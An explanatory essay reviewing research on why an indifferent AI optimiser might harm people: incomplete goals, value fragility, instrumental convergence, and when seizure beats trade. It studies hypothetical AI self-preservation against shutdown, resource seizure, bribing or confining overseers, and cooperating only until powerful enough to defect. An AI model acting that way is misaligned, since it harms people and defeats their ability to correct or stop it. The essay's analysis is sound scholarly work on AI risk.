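*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar assumption central to its model, in which catastrophe results from an agent's competence. The paper contrasts an agent that acts without information about the world or human preferences with one that knows the world well but pursues a goal containing no such information. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there. But if a superintelligent robot had an untrained network as its reward function, giving arbitrary scores to what its cameras recorded, it would do everything in its power to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting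 world might look nothing like ours.

The "contemporary value" is their term for the human value of the best uninformed way of acting, and the "primordial value" is their term for that of the best uninformed goal. They consider cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. This gap is an assumption about the world, and it plays much the same role as the cost of leaving present conditions in the worked example. If most outcomes that a capable agent could bring about were good for people, a goal with no information about people would do little harm.

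Given the gap, Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about human preferences a goal must contain for a fully capable optimiser to be safe. They measure this in bits:

information ≥ (1/p) · [ V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)) ]

V is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and q is slightly above the primordial value. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest of these chances. The theorem assumes that the human values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and are independent of what the agent can bring about.

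The bound can be small. If p is one in a million, V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the goal must contain at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. The bound becomes impractically large if good outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that writes and runs a company's software, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable.

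The independence assumption is also very strong, since an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about an almost identical one. Marklund and colleagues prove another version in which outcomes fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value but the values of different groups are still independent. They argue that the requirement could remain enormous, though real human preferences presumably have much more structure than this.

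They also prove that weak optimisation can be beneficial. With finitely many policies and outcomes, a goal containing any positive amount of information can raise human value above the contemporary level if the agent pursues it gently enough. This requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they are for people, so that choosing between them can help. The worked example shows the same pattern when A favours people, since moving a short distance helps them but moving a long distance harms them.

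### Goals that leave something out

Most designers would at least try to include some of what people value in a system's goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when they include only part of it. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world and always want more of each. A robot's goal rises with some of these attributes and omits the rest. Every attribute uses up a limited stock of resources, and each has a lowest possible level.

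They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute its goal leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the goal includes. The proof assumes that the goal and the resource constraint are continuous and strictly increase with each attribute they cover.

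Their main example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. To illustrate with other numbers, suppose the four start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. A system told to maximise only revenue and engagement might first move to 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises the total to 20, the highest possible. But it would continue to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

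An unmentioned attribute can fall to its lowest level without causing disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns the states of the world that the resource constraint allows and that give people utility of at least u. Their condition is that the set of these states is compact for every u. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. They prove that the condition holds if and only if incomplete goals can do arbitrarily great harm. By this they mean that for any incomplete goal of the kind described, any u and any unmentioned attribute, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's lowest level is below it, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or less.

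Three conditions together guarantee compactness. As people get more of an attribute, its benefit relative to the resources it uses must never rise and must fall towards zero. Total benefit and total resource use must each be the sum of separate amounts for each attribute. Each extra unit of any attribute must use at least some fixed amount of resources.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because an attribute's lowest possible level may not be very low. In his example, people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone gives them about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That leaves them worse off if they started with 3 units of each, but better off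 if they started with 2 of each.

Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail even with such a limit. Neth instead proposes "Actual Balance", which holds if some attribute the proxy leaves out is currently above its lowest level, and every possible world where it is at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Oxygen is a candidate, since no quantity of paperclips would make up for having none. If Actual Balance holds and optimisation settles on a final state, people end up worse off than they started.

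Actual Balance is a weaker and more believable assumption than the one in the worked example, which requires that change in every direction harms people. Actual Balance requires only that people have at least one thing they cannot do without, that the goal leaves it out, and that keeping it uses resources. Like the earlier theorems, however, it concerns the long run. Neth points out that nobody can say how soon the harm will arrive without knowing more about how the optimiser works.

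These results are about goals that omit part of what people value, while a paperclip goal omits nearly all of it. Neth observes that the theorem about unmentioned attributes still holds if people do not care about what the optimiser is maximising, so it covers paperclips too. It depends on the assumption that everything people value competes with paperclips for the same resources, so the model would not fit a valley where healthier workers made more paperclips.

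### Goals that leave nothing out

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a goal can include everything people care about and still lead to disaster. The paper calls a goal catastrophic if pursuing it with ever greater power brings expected human value down to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities of different states and whichever optimiser pursues the goal. A goal is *η-catastrophic* if expected human value ends up at or below some level η, which must be lower than the best people could hope for.

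They illustrate the problem with a restaurant. An AI buys the ingredients and cooks the meals, and its score rises with the number of meals and with customer satisfaction. Suppose the owner values one point of satisfaction as much as ten meals, while the AI treats it as worth one. The AI can serve 50 good meals with a satisfaction score of 9, or 100 poor ones with a score of 1. The good meals are worth 140 to the owner and the poor ones 110, but the AI scores them at 59 and 101, so it serves the poor meals. In the original example, the AI can score highest by sacrificing satisfaction completely for more meals, even though more satisfaction always raises its score.

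The theorem behind this example covers any finite list of attributes, provided that the set of possible combinations is bounded. Human value and the AI's goal must both be continuous and rise strictly with every attribute. An η-catastrophic goal of this kind exists if and only if at least one combination from which no attribute can increase without another decreasing is worth η or less to people. Such combinations at the very edge of what is possible also count.

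A goal can be catastrophic in the full sense only if at least one possible combination of attributes, compared with each of the others, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one. Cross and colleagues say this is possible but not very natural. A goal that includes everything people value therefore gives them some protection, because an optimiser pursuing it will at least take any opportunity to increase one attribute without reducing the others.

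Cross and colleagues also consider tests that compare an AI's values with human values directly. Suppose there are finitely many possible states, each valued between 0 and 1, and people value some more than others but consider none perfect. A catastrophic goal can then pass unless the test requires agreement on every state. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings, but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash.

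If people rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings, the test can be slightly more lenient. A catastrophic goal can pass only if the test allows disagreement on more states than people rate as perfect.

There is no such safety in a continuous world, where a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and human and AI values vary continuously and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The test samples states from a probability density, and a goal passes if disagreements with human values larger than some tolerance are rarer than some limit. For any tolerance and limit above zero, however small, some catastrophic goal will pass. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a very thin spike to human values at the worst possible state. A random sample will almost certainly miss the spike, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will find it.

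These theorems prove that such goals exist, but the authors stress that the results do not show how likely training is to produce one. A goal that matches human values everywhere except at the single worst state would be an odd result of training. Learning methods tend to favour simple functions, which may make such exceptions rare, though what counts as simple depends on the method.

### Is human value fragile?

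In January 2009, before any of these theorems, Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future which does not inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". People value many different things, and he claimed that for more than one of them, though not all, losing that one thing could be enough to ruin the future.

Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have almost all human values. One lacks only boredom, so it works out the best possible experience and repeats it for ever. Another enjoys the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it has the feelings without discovering anything or helping anyone. A third makes real discoveries but does not value conscious experience, and no conscious being exists to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure that this last mind is possible.

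Each example removes a whole category of value, so the examples do not show that every small error would be as bad. Yudkowsky leaves most of the argument for his claim to his other essays. The examples also concern the worth of the future as a whole, not the interests of people alive today. Someone might live comfortably in a world that later becomes an endless repetition of one experience.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a clearer example of a small error with a large effect. An agent can wait at an instrumental goal or move on to its final goal, which earns a large reward, M. After reaching the final goal, it must spend, say, 1,000 steps in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the designers' only mistake is to give a reward of M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal. Reaching the final goal earns roughly M/1,000 per step on average, so the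 agent earns far more reward by staying at the instrumental goal and never moving on to the final one.

The more general argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Two goals may agree well on familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger set, and the goals may disagree about options far from the familiar ones. The option that is best by the slightly wrong goal might then be no better for people than one picked at random. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the agreement breaks down as options become less familiar, which the argument leaves open.

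### Would people be paperclippers to one another?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, points out that this argument also applies to people, since their values differ too. Some of his friends think that a universe of repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences inside a simulation, would be excellent. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would destroy almost everything of value if they had enough power.

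People who seem to agree can also want very different things in extreme cases. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They would support many of the same charities, but Carlsmith describes how, with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and the negative utilitarians for nothingness. Even two people who wanted to fill the universe with pleasure might disagree about what kind. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should not trust your own future self, whose values might shift slightly after reading a book or falling in love.

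Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would use such power to produce something far better than paperclips, and he uses the example to question how much the argument for fragility proves. Someone who wants to apply the argument to AI but not to people has to identify a relevant difference. One possible difference is that most people would come to hold similar values if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

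The worked example suggests another way a powerful person differs from a paperclip maximiser. Suppose Bob and Sally's preferred directions have a cosine of 0.99, and moving away from present conditions harms them equally. If Bob could rearrange the world as he liked, he would stop at distance 1,000, where a further step would harm him more than it helped. Sally would gain 990 from movement in her preferred direction and lose 500 from leaving present conditions, a net gain of 490. The most she could have gained with the same power is 500. If the cosine were only 0.01, she would have a net loss of 490. Bob's power is safe for Sally because they want similar things and because he also needs air and a bearable temperature. A paperclip maximiser neither wants what Sally wants nor needs those conditions, and it would not stop at distance 1,000.

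This calculation shows that small differences need not lead to disaster, and that "fragile" is a matter of degree. It does not refute the argument for fragility, because it assumes that the cosine stays at 0.99 however far Bob goes. The argument is that agreement weakens in extreme cases, as it does for the two kinds of utilitarian.

Carlsmith argues that people have never had identical values and live together partly because nobody has been able to remake the world alone, so the danger from AI is at least as much about the balance of power as about values. A reader of the essay added that the arrival of more agents with different values is not always bad for those already here, since most people are probably better off in a world of 8 billion than in one of 800 million, even though each has a smaller share of power.

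That comparison is encouraging, but the extra 7 billion people are about as powerful as everyone else, and most of them care somewhat about others. Carlsmith warns that a world of many competing AIs would not necessarily be safe either. He says it would be no surprise if agents that held almost all the power and were entirely indifferent to people treated them badly, however many such agents there were.

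## Why might an indifferent optimiser take what people need?

An indifferent optimiser may take what people need because the same resources are useful for many different goals, a pattern called instrumental convergence. An agent can use land, water and electricity to make paperclips, make thumbtacks or calculate pi, and people already depend on these resources. If an optimiser's goal pointed in a random direction, its first steps would be as likely to help people as to harm them, but instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that this holds for real optimisers.

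The argument from this observation to disaster depends on three separate claims that people often treat as one: resources are useful for almost any goal, a powerful agent will seek them without limit, and it will take them from people. The AI at the mill could find extra water useful but stop once its reservoir was full. It could also seek more water than any reservoir holds, but pipe it from a valley where nobody lives.

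### Means that suit almost any end

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a harmless goal does not guarantee a harmless AI. He expected advanced AI systems to try to behave roughly like the rational agents of economic theory. Almost any such system, he argued, will protect its utility function from modification, avoid harm to itself, acquire resources, and use them efficiently. It will also protect whatever it uses to measure its success. If the counter at the mill jams at 1,000,000, the AI can no longer tell which of its policies make more paperclips, so it has a reason to keep the counter working.

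Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. His example is that most adults have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He instead calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. How the world works determines whether a goal is useful in this way, but an agent will pursue it for that reason only if it notices this and chooses its actions by their expected results.

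Self-preservation is the simplest case. Suppose the AI at the mill expects to make a million paperclips next year if it keeps running, and none if someone switches it off. Its goal then gives it a reason to stay on, even if it has no fear of death. This holds only if the goal extends into the future and the AI expects that nothing else would do the job as well. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an exception in which two AIs have the same goal, and the less capable one might destroy itself to leave the stronger one in control.

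Bostrom next lists keeping one's final goal, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes whether rationality requires this. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but once it has dropped the goal, it can no longer fail in this way. This argument seems right for an agent whose goal fades, but it is less convincing for one that *decides* to drop its goal, because when it decides, it still wants paperclips and expects to get fewer of them. And an AI designed to choose whatever leads to the most paperclips will usually keep its goal, whether or not rationality requires it to.

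Knowledge is useful too, up to a price. In the earlier example of the two furnaces, the best the AI could expect without knowing the weather was 2.5 million paperclips, from furnace *a*. With a perfect weather forecast, it would choose *a* for a wet summer and *b* for a dry one, and could expect

½ × 4 million + ½ × 3 million = 3.5 million

The forecast is therefore worth a million paperclips, and the AI would do without one that required giving up more than that. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to intelligence and technology, which take effort to acquire and integrate. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to be clever. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. But Bostrom expects an agent to value becoming more intelligent very highly in at least one special case, when its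 goal is fairly open-ended and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence.

### What would randomly chosen goals favour?

These examples don't show how general the pattern is, and several researchers have tried to prove results about it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists four such attempts, including a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues on optimal policies and the value of keeping options open. A small example shows how such an argument can work.

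Suppose an AI can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it bring about any of nine others. Each of the ten outcomes gets a score drawn independently from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so keeping running is optimal with probability 9/10. If keeping running makes k outcomes available instead of nine, the probability is k/(k + 1).

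The exact distribution of scores hardly matters. Rotating any ten different scores through the ten outcomes, one place at a time, gives ten arrangements. In nine of them, the highest score lands on an outcome that the AI can reach only by running.

This argument assumes that the AI knows where each action leads, can reach all nine outcomes and always chooses the best. It also depends on what counts as a separate outcome. If people might do any of nine different things after shutting the AI down, shutdown also leads to nine possible outcomes, and running no longer offers more. The AI would still usually do better by running, because it would then choose the outcome itself, whereas after a shutdown people would choose.

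Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to investigate what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. Two of the biases Gallow found are towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's desires. The size of these biases depends on the options. In the invented examples below, the agent's utility for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others.

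| Option | Alternatives | Chance that the option is best | Chance if there were no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose later between two outcomes | One fixed outcome | 2/3 (67%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| Toss a coin between two outcomes | Two other outcomes, each certain | 7/24 (29%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Keep present desires, then choose between two outcomes | Acquire unrelated desires, then choose between two other outcomes | 17/24 (71%) | 1/2 (50%) |

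The coin toss does badly because its value is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number. Its disadvantage grows with the number of alternatives. Against nine certain outcomes, it is best only 3.6% of the time, compared with 10% if there were no bias. Keeping its desires helps an agent for a similar reason, since a future self with unrelated desires would make choices that are effectively random by the agent's present standard.

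These biases are modest when options are few and can become large when there are many. But none of the examples involves taking anything from anyone. A bias towards keeping options open might lead the AI at the mill to seize the river, or to stay on good terms with everyone who lives beside it. Random desires are also a poor model of an AI whose makers choose its training, for the same reason that counting possible functions is a poor guide to what a neural network will learn. A trained system can be very capable without following the optimal policy for any simple reward. Gallow writes that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair".

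### How much is enough?

People gather far more than they need to stay alive, partly to gain status, friends and influence. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without these social motives could still want far more than a modest amount of resources, because with mature technology it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it valued, including backups and defences. Acquiring more would also take little effort. The superintelligence could launch a von Neumann probe, a spaceship that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, and a single successful launch would be enough to gradually colonise much of the observable universe, provided nobody else lived there.

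Even an agent with a narrow goal might take resources that people need. If it cared only about what happened on its home planet, it could still use distant matter to build defences for that planet and computers to plan how best to use it. Bostrom also imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck its count.

As an invented example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and that each check, with any repairs, halves the remaining chance of a mistake. The nth check then raises its chance of success by 0.01/2ⁿ. If every check also carries a one-in-a-million risk of damaging a paperclip, the 13th is just worth doing because it adds about 1.2 in a million, but the 14th is not because it adds only 0.6 in a million. If checking carries no risk or other drawback, the agent never has a reason to stop. A small drawback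 is enough to make this agent stop, but an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be harder to satisfy.

Impatience would not necessarily stop an agent from sending out probes to gather resources. If the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, it discounts what a later probe would gather and the resources needed to launch it by roughly the same factor. A launch that is worthwhile now could therefore still be worthwhile in a hundred million years.

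Bostrom also limits the conclusion to a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He notes that an agent without easy ways to gather and use resources may find expansion not worth the effort, and one that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. If an agent suspects that other superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons to expand in ways that Bostrom says nobody fully understands.

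Unlimited acquisition therefore requires an agent that cares about long-run outcomes and for which the next unit of resources is always worth more than what the agent gives up to get it. Whether AIs will be like this is a further question. *The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, lists as a separate claim that a superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes the incentive to remove inconsistent preferences, like those of the metal trader's customer, as one pressure in that direction. However, a consistent goal can still be easy to satisfy.

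Critics often dispute this step. *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, objects to what it calls the "absolute fanatical maximiser" assumption. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) agrees that alien motives would be dangerous in an AI that had long-term goals for the world and optimised for them extremely hard. But he thinks developers should mostly avoid building such AIs, and aim for ones that follow instructions and reject seizing power in itself, whatever the results might be. He admits that an AI with some long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its scruples did not cover.

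### Taking it from people

Two agents can have compatible goals and still conflict. Suppose one wants every roof in the valley to be white and the other wants every room to be warm. Both may get what they want for years. But once the paint factory and the heaters together need more electricity than the power station can supply, each agent can get more electricity only if the other gets less.

An AI with advanced technology could gain by taking energy from a valley where people live, even if it could get plenty of electricity without troubling anyone. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and nobody is using the asteroids, but the AI could use those sources and the valley too. Suppose the asteroids would supply a million units of energy, and the valley would supply one unit but take a tenth of a unit to use. Adding the valley would leave the AI 0.9 units better off,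 however much it gets from elsewhere.

If the AI had only a few machines, abundant resources elsewhere would protect people for a while, because it would send the machines to the richest places first. The protection would be permanent if taking the valley always used more resources than the AI would gain from it.

People could also lose what they need even if the AI has no use for anything they own. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. The number of horses fell dramatically after cars were invented, though the people who bought cars had nothing against horses.

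An indifferent AI might also act against people because they could interfere with it. According to the If Anyone Builds It supplement, a superintelligence would prefer reliable plans, and so would prefer plans in which other agents make few of the important decisions. It would also prefer fast plans, other things being equal, because they leave less time for something to go wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the villagers will shut the mill down before it makes its next million paperclips. The AI would give up as many as 100,000 paperclips to remove that risk. It might make itself useful to the villagers, bribe them or lock them up, and if it is indifferent to them, it will choose whichever method gives it the most paperclips.

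People might see only good behaviour from an indifferent AI for a long time. Bostrom says it may be possible to arrange things so that an AI's best way to calculate more digits of pi is to promote human welfare. If it could later expect to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once. Its final goal would be the same throughout, so its earlier cooperation would be poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

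The supplement's other main reason is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. A rival might destroy the first AI or force it to share the universe, and the first AI would not control when the rival appeared. Building several superintelligences to balance one another would not remove this motive, because once they had divided the resources among themselves, they would not want to divide them again with newcomers.

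An AI could have far more to lose from a rival AI that people might build than to gain from taking what people own. If it expects to colonise a billion planets, a one-in-a-million chance of losing half of them to a rival is an average loss of 500 planets, while people have only one. This gives the AI a reason to control computer factories and research laboratories, but not necessarily to kill everyone. People would still lose some control over their future, and they might be killed if the AI found that easier than supervising them for ever. A superintelligence too far ahead for any newcomer to threaten would not have this reason to control or kill people.

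All these routes to harm depend on how powerful the AI is relative to people, as well as on its goals. For any of them to occur, the AI must be able to prevail without losing too much, and it must have no better option, such as trading with people.

### Is the concept clear enough to predict anything?

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world. Arepo suspects that nobody can repair the definition, and thinks that even on the most favourable reading, the concept describes AI behaviour much less well than a good general model should. Arepo also places it among sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, very few of which came true.

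Arepo nevertheless worries that forecasts of AI takeover rely heavily on the concept, and that these forecasts may do harm by justifying warlike and nationalistic feeling. The essay also criticises how people have applied the concept to a recent attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Arepo claims no expertise in the field and calls the essay a work in progress. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an article marking a year since the book came out, describes swarms of AI agents working together that summer to acquire resources, among other things.

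Arepo summarises the concept as the claims that an AI must optimise to achieve its goals reliably, and that the best outcomes for an arbitrary agent are unlikely to leave humans in control. Bostrom's definition does not mention humans or control. Someone could accept its implication that resources are useful for most goals and still reject everything in Arepo's summary. This supports the complaint that people use one name for several ideas, but it does not show that the ideas are incoherent. The usual remedy is to say which idea is meant.

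In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin makes the more exact criticism that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this leaves open what the action should be compared with. Suppose the mill has a 50% chance of meeting its target if the AI changes nothing, 60% if it buys more steel and 90% if it repairs the furnace. Buying steel promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but sets it back compared with repairing the furnace. If the AI has time for only one of them, it will repair the furnace and not buy the steel, even though more steel would help. Sharadin considers accounts of this kind and another based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the frightening conclusions.

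The steel example shows that an agent has reason to acquire a useful resource only if doing so is worth more than whatever else it could do with the same effort. This seriously limits an agent that can do only a few things at a time, but it would limit a superintelligence much less, which could buy the steel and repair the furnace at the same time.

Bostrom predicts that an agent will pursue convergent goals, but not how, because it may find ways that people would not think of. This prediction is vague, but it could still be proved false. Researchers could give an AI system many unrelated tasks, offer it extra computing power at a known price, and record when it accepted. If it accepted no more often when the extra power would help than when it would not, the prediction would be wrong about that system.

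Passing this test would show only that the system seeks resources when they are useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a much stronger version of the convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. To find out whether the system would ever stop acquiring resources, researchers would have to keep offering it computing power long after it had enough to finish the task. They would also have to offer it computing power that somebody else was using, to see whether it would take resources from people.

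## When would it pay an indifferent optimiser to trade with people or leave them alone?

An AI that could seize the villagers' water might still do better to buy it or get water somewhere else. Seizing things uses resources, risks retaliation and can destroy what the taker wants. An indifferent AI will compare these losses with the resources it would spend on the alternatives, and choose whichever option leaves it with the most paperclips.

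Two parties are in total conflict only if every change that helps one hurts the other, as in chess. Neighbours are rarely in that position. A mill and a village may need the same water, yet both would suffer if the dam burst, and each may have something to sell the other. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive situation because the parties share some interests and are opposed on others.

Even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding the destruction of war. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine a war between people and an AI over all the world's resources. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and the war destroys 20% of the resources, so each side's expected share is 0.5 × 80% = 40%. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both.

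The peaceful terms may still leave the weaker side with very little. Suppose instead that the AI has a 99% chance of winning and that the war would destroy only 1% of the resources. By fighting, the AI can expect 98.01% of the resources and people can expect 0.99%. Both sides would still gain from some peaceful division, but people could get at most 1.99%. If the AI were certain to win without destroying any resources, it would have no reason to offer people anything.

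### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Some optimists about AI argue that agents with different goals have long shared the Earth, and that their relationships mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, which are easier prey. Mutual benefit is also possible between very unequal species. People could probably exterminate bees, but protect them because they pollinate crops.

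Most people never think about plankton, and they avoid jellyfish stings by swimming somewhere else, which is easier than trying to wipe out the jellyfish. Rival companies, and even rival criminal gangs, often look for new customers or divide up a market when destroying each other would be too expensive.

The optimists expect the same pattern with AI because greater ability makes peaceful options easier as well as violent ones. A superintelligence could exterminate or avoid people more easily than people could exterminate or avoid jellyfish. It would also be better at finding opportunities for trade. People can't hire ants to inspect narrow pipes because there is no way to explain the job to them, but an AI could tell people what it wanted and what it would offer in return.

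Ability alone does not determine which option takes the fewest resources, but greater ability may reduce the resources needed for some options more than others. Gangs avoid all-out war partly because their rivals can hit back, but a superintelligence might have little to fear from retaliation. Bees are safe partly because nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate crops, and a sufficiently inventive species might find one.

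Counting people's peaceful relationships with other species is also misleading. People ignore most plankton because they have little use for the places where plankton live. People were just as indifferent to many of the rainforest species they harmed by clearing land. An AI that expanded much further than people have would leave fewer places unused.

Being useful doesn't guarantee a good life either. Domestic cats get food and shelter, and may be better off than they would be in the wild. But as Salib and Goldstein point out, the industrial-scale mistreatment of animals in factory farms is legal and common, and many consumers will pay little to prevent it. Farmers have good reason to keep chickens in existence, but the chickens benefit little from this.

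### How much would an all-powerful ruler take?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that people could avoid the worst outcomes even if an AI were much stronger than they are and gave their welfare no weight. He imagines an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from the people who own it or steal it. He then weakens the people's position step by step.

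At first, people can punish theft, for example by limiting the AI's electricity. The AI will buy the zinc if it expects a punishment worse than paying. It will expect such a punishment only if carrying it out would harm people less than putting up with the theft. This protection requires a rough balance of power between people and the AI.

In the next case, people can no longer punish the AI, but they can move to territory controlled by an equally strong rival that takes less. The local AI may then "skim", taking little enough that people stay. People need no power of their own for this to work, but there must be a balance of power among the AIs. The AIs must also want what people produce, and must not agree among themselves to treat people equally badly.

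If one AI controls everyone and nobody can leave, Thompson relies on an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler with lasting control over a territory has an "encompassing interest" in what its subjects produce, because taking too much now leaves less to take later. Suppose people produce 100(1 − t) when the ruler takes a share t, since they work less if they keep less. The ruler's revenue is then

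revenue = t × 100(1 − t)

| Share taken | People produce | Ruler gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue peaks at 25, when the ruler takes half. An indifferent ruler would stop there because taking more would reduce its own income. People survive under this arrangement, but it is far from neutral, since they keep only a quarter of what they would have had without a ruler.

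The ruler also has to be patient. Once people have produced 50 in the expectation of keeping half, it could seize all 50. Suppose they would then produce only 5 a year, all of which it would take. By Thompson's formula, continuing to tax is at least as good for the ruler if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s) = (50 − 25) / (50 − 5) ≈ 0.56

S is what it gets by seizing everything, T is its yearly tax revenue, and s is what it gets each year after a seizure. The discount factor, δ, is the value it places on income a year from now as a fraction of the same income today.

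Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan, and warns that designing AIs to be short-sighted might make them more predatory. But a long life does not make an agent patient if its goal is only to make paperclips this year.

An optimiser also has less reason to hold back if others bear the losses it causes. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy Jewish merchants. This damaged Portuguese trade as a whole, but the Inquisition could use what it seized to pursue more victims. Several AIs taking from the same people might behave similarly, because most of the damage each one caused would fall on the others.

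### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in what people will produce later. Thompson borrows a solution from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, and people deliver the zinc afterwards because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

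The AI will pay if the zinc, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people and doing something else. If the zinc would be worth 10 delivered immediately and the alternative is worth 8, the AI pays only if it values later delivery at 80% or more of that 10. Otherwise it leaves people alone with their meagre living.

This depends on the AI wanting something that does not yet exist and so can't be stolen, such as zinc that nobody has mined. But the AI can still seize the mine. It might also force people to work by threatening them, which the model leaves out. Thompson discusses slavery separately, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education where these increased output. But people also have interests that may not affect output, such as deciding for themselves how to live.

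### When the ruler does not need its subjects

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is short-sighted. But in all of these cases, the AI is unable to get rid of people and use their resources to produce things for itself.

Adding that option to Olson's example changes the result. Suppose the ruler could get 40 from the same land and energy without people. The most it can get by taxing them is 25, so displacing them would bring in an extra 15. It will displace them unless that costs more than 15.

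That comparison covers a single year. If displacing people causes the ruler a one-time loss but brings it 15 every year, the total gain is worth 15/(1 − δ) to the ruler. It would then accept a loss of up to 150 if δ is 0.9, and up to 1,500 if δ is 0.99. Patience therefore makes replacing people more attractive here, although it protects them from plunder in Thompson's model.

Thompson expects people to remain useful because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI is better than people at mining zinc, its computing power may be worth more for designing nanomachines, so it may do better to leave the mining to people. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, by Yudkowsky, works through an example with two imaginary countries.

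| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

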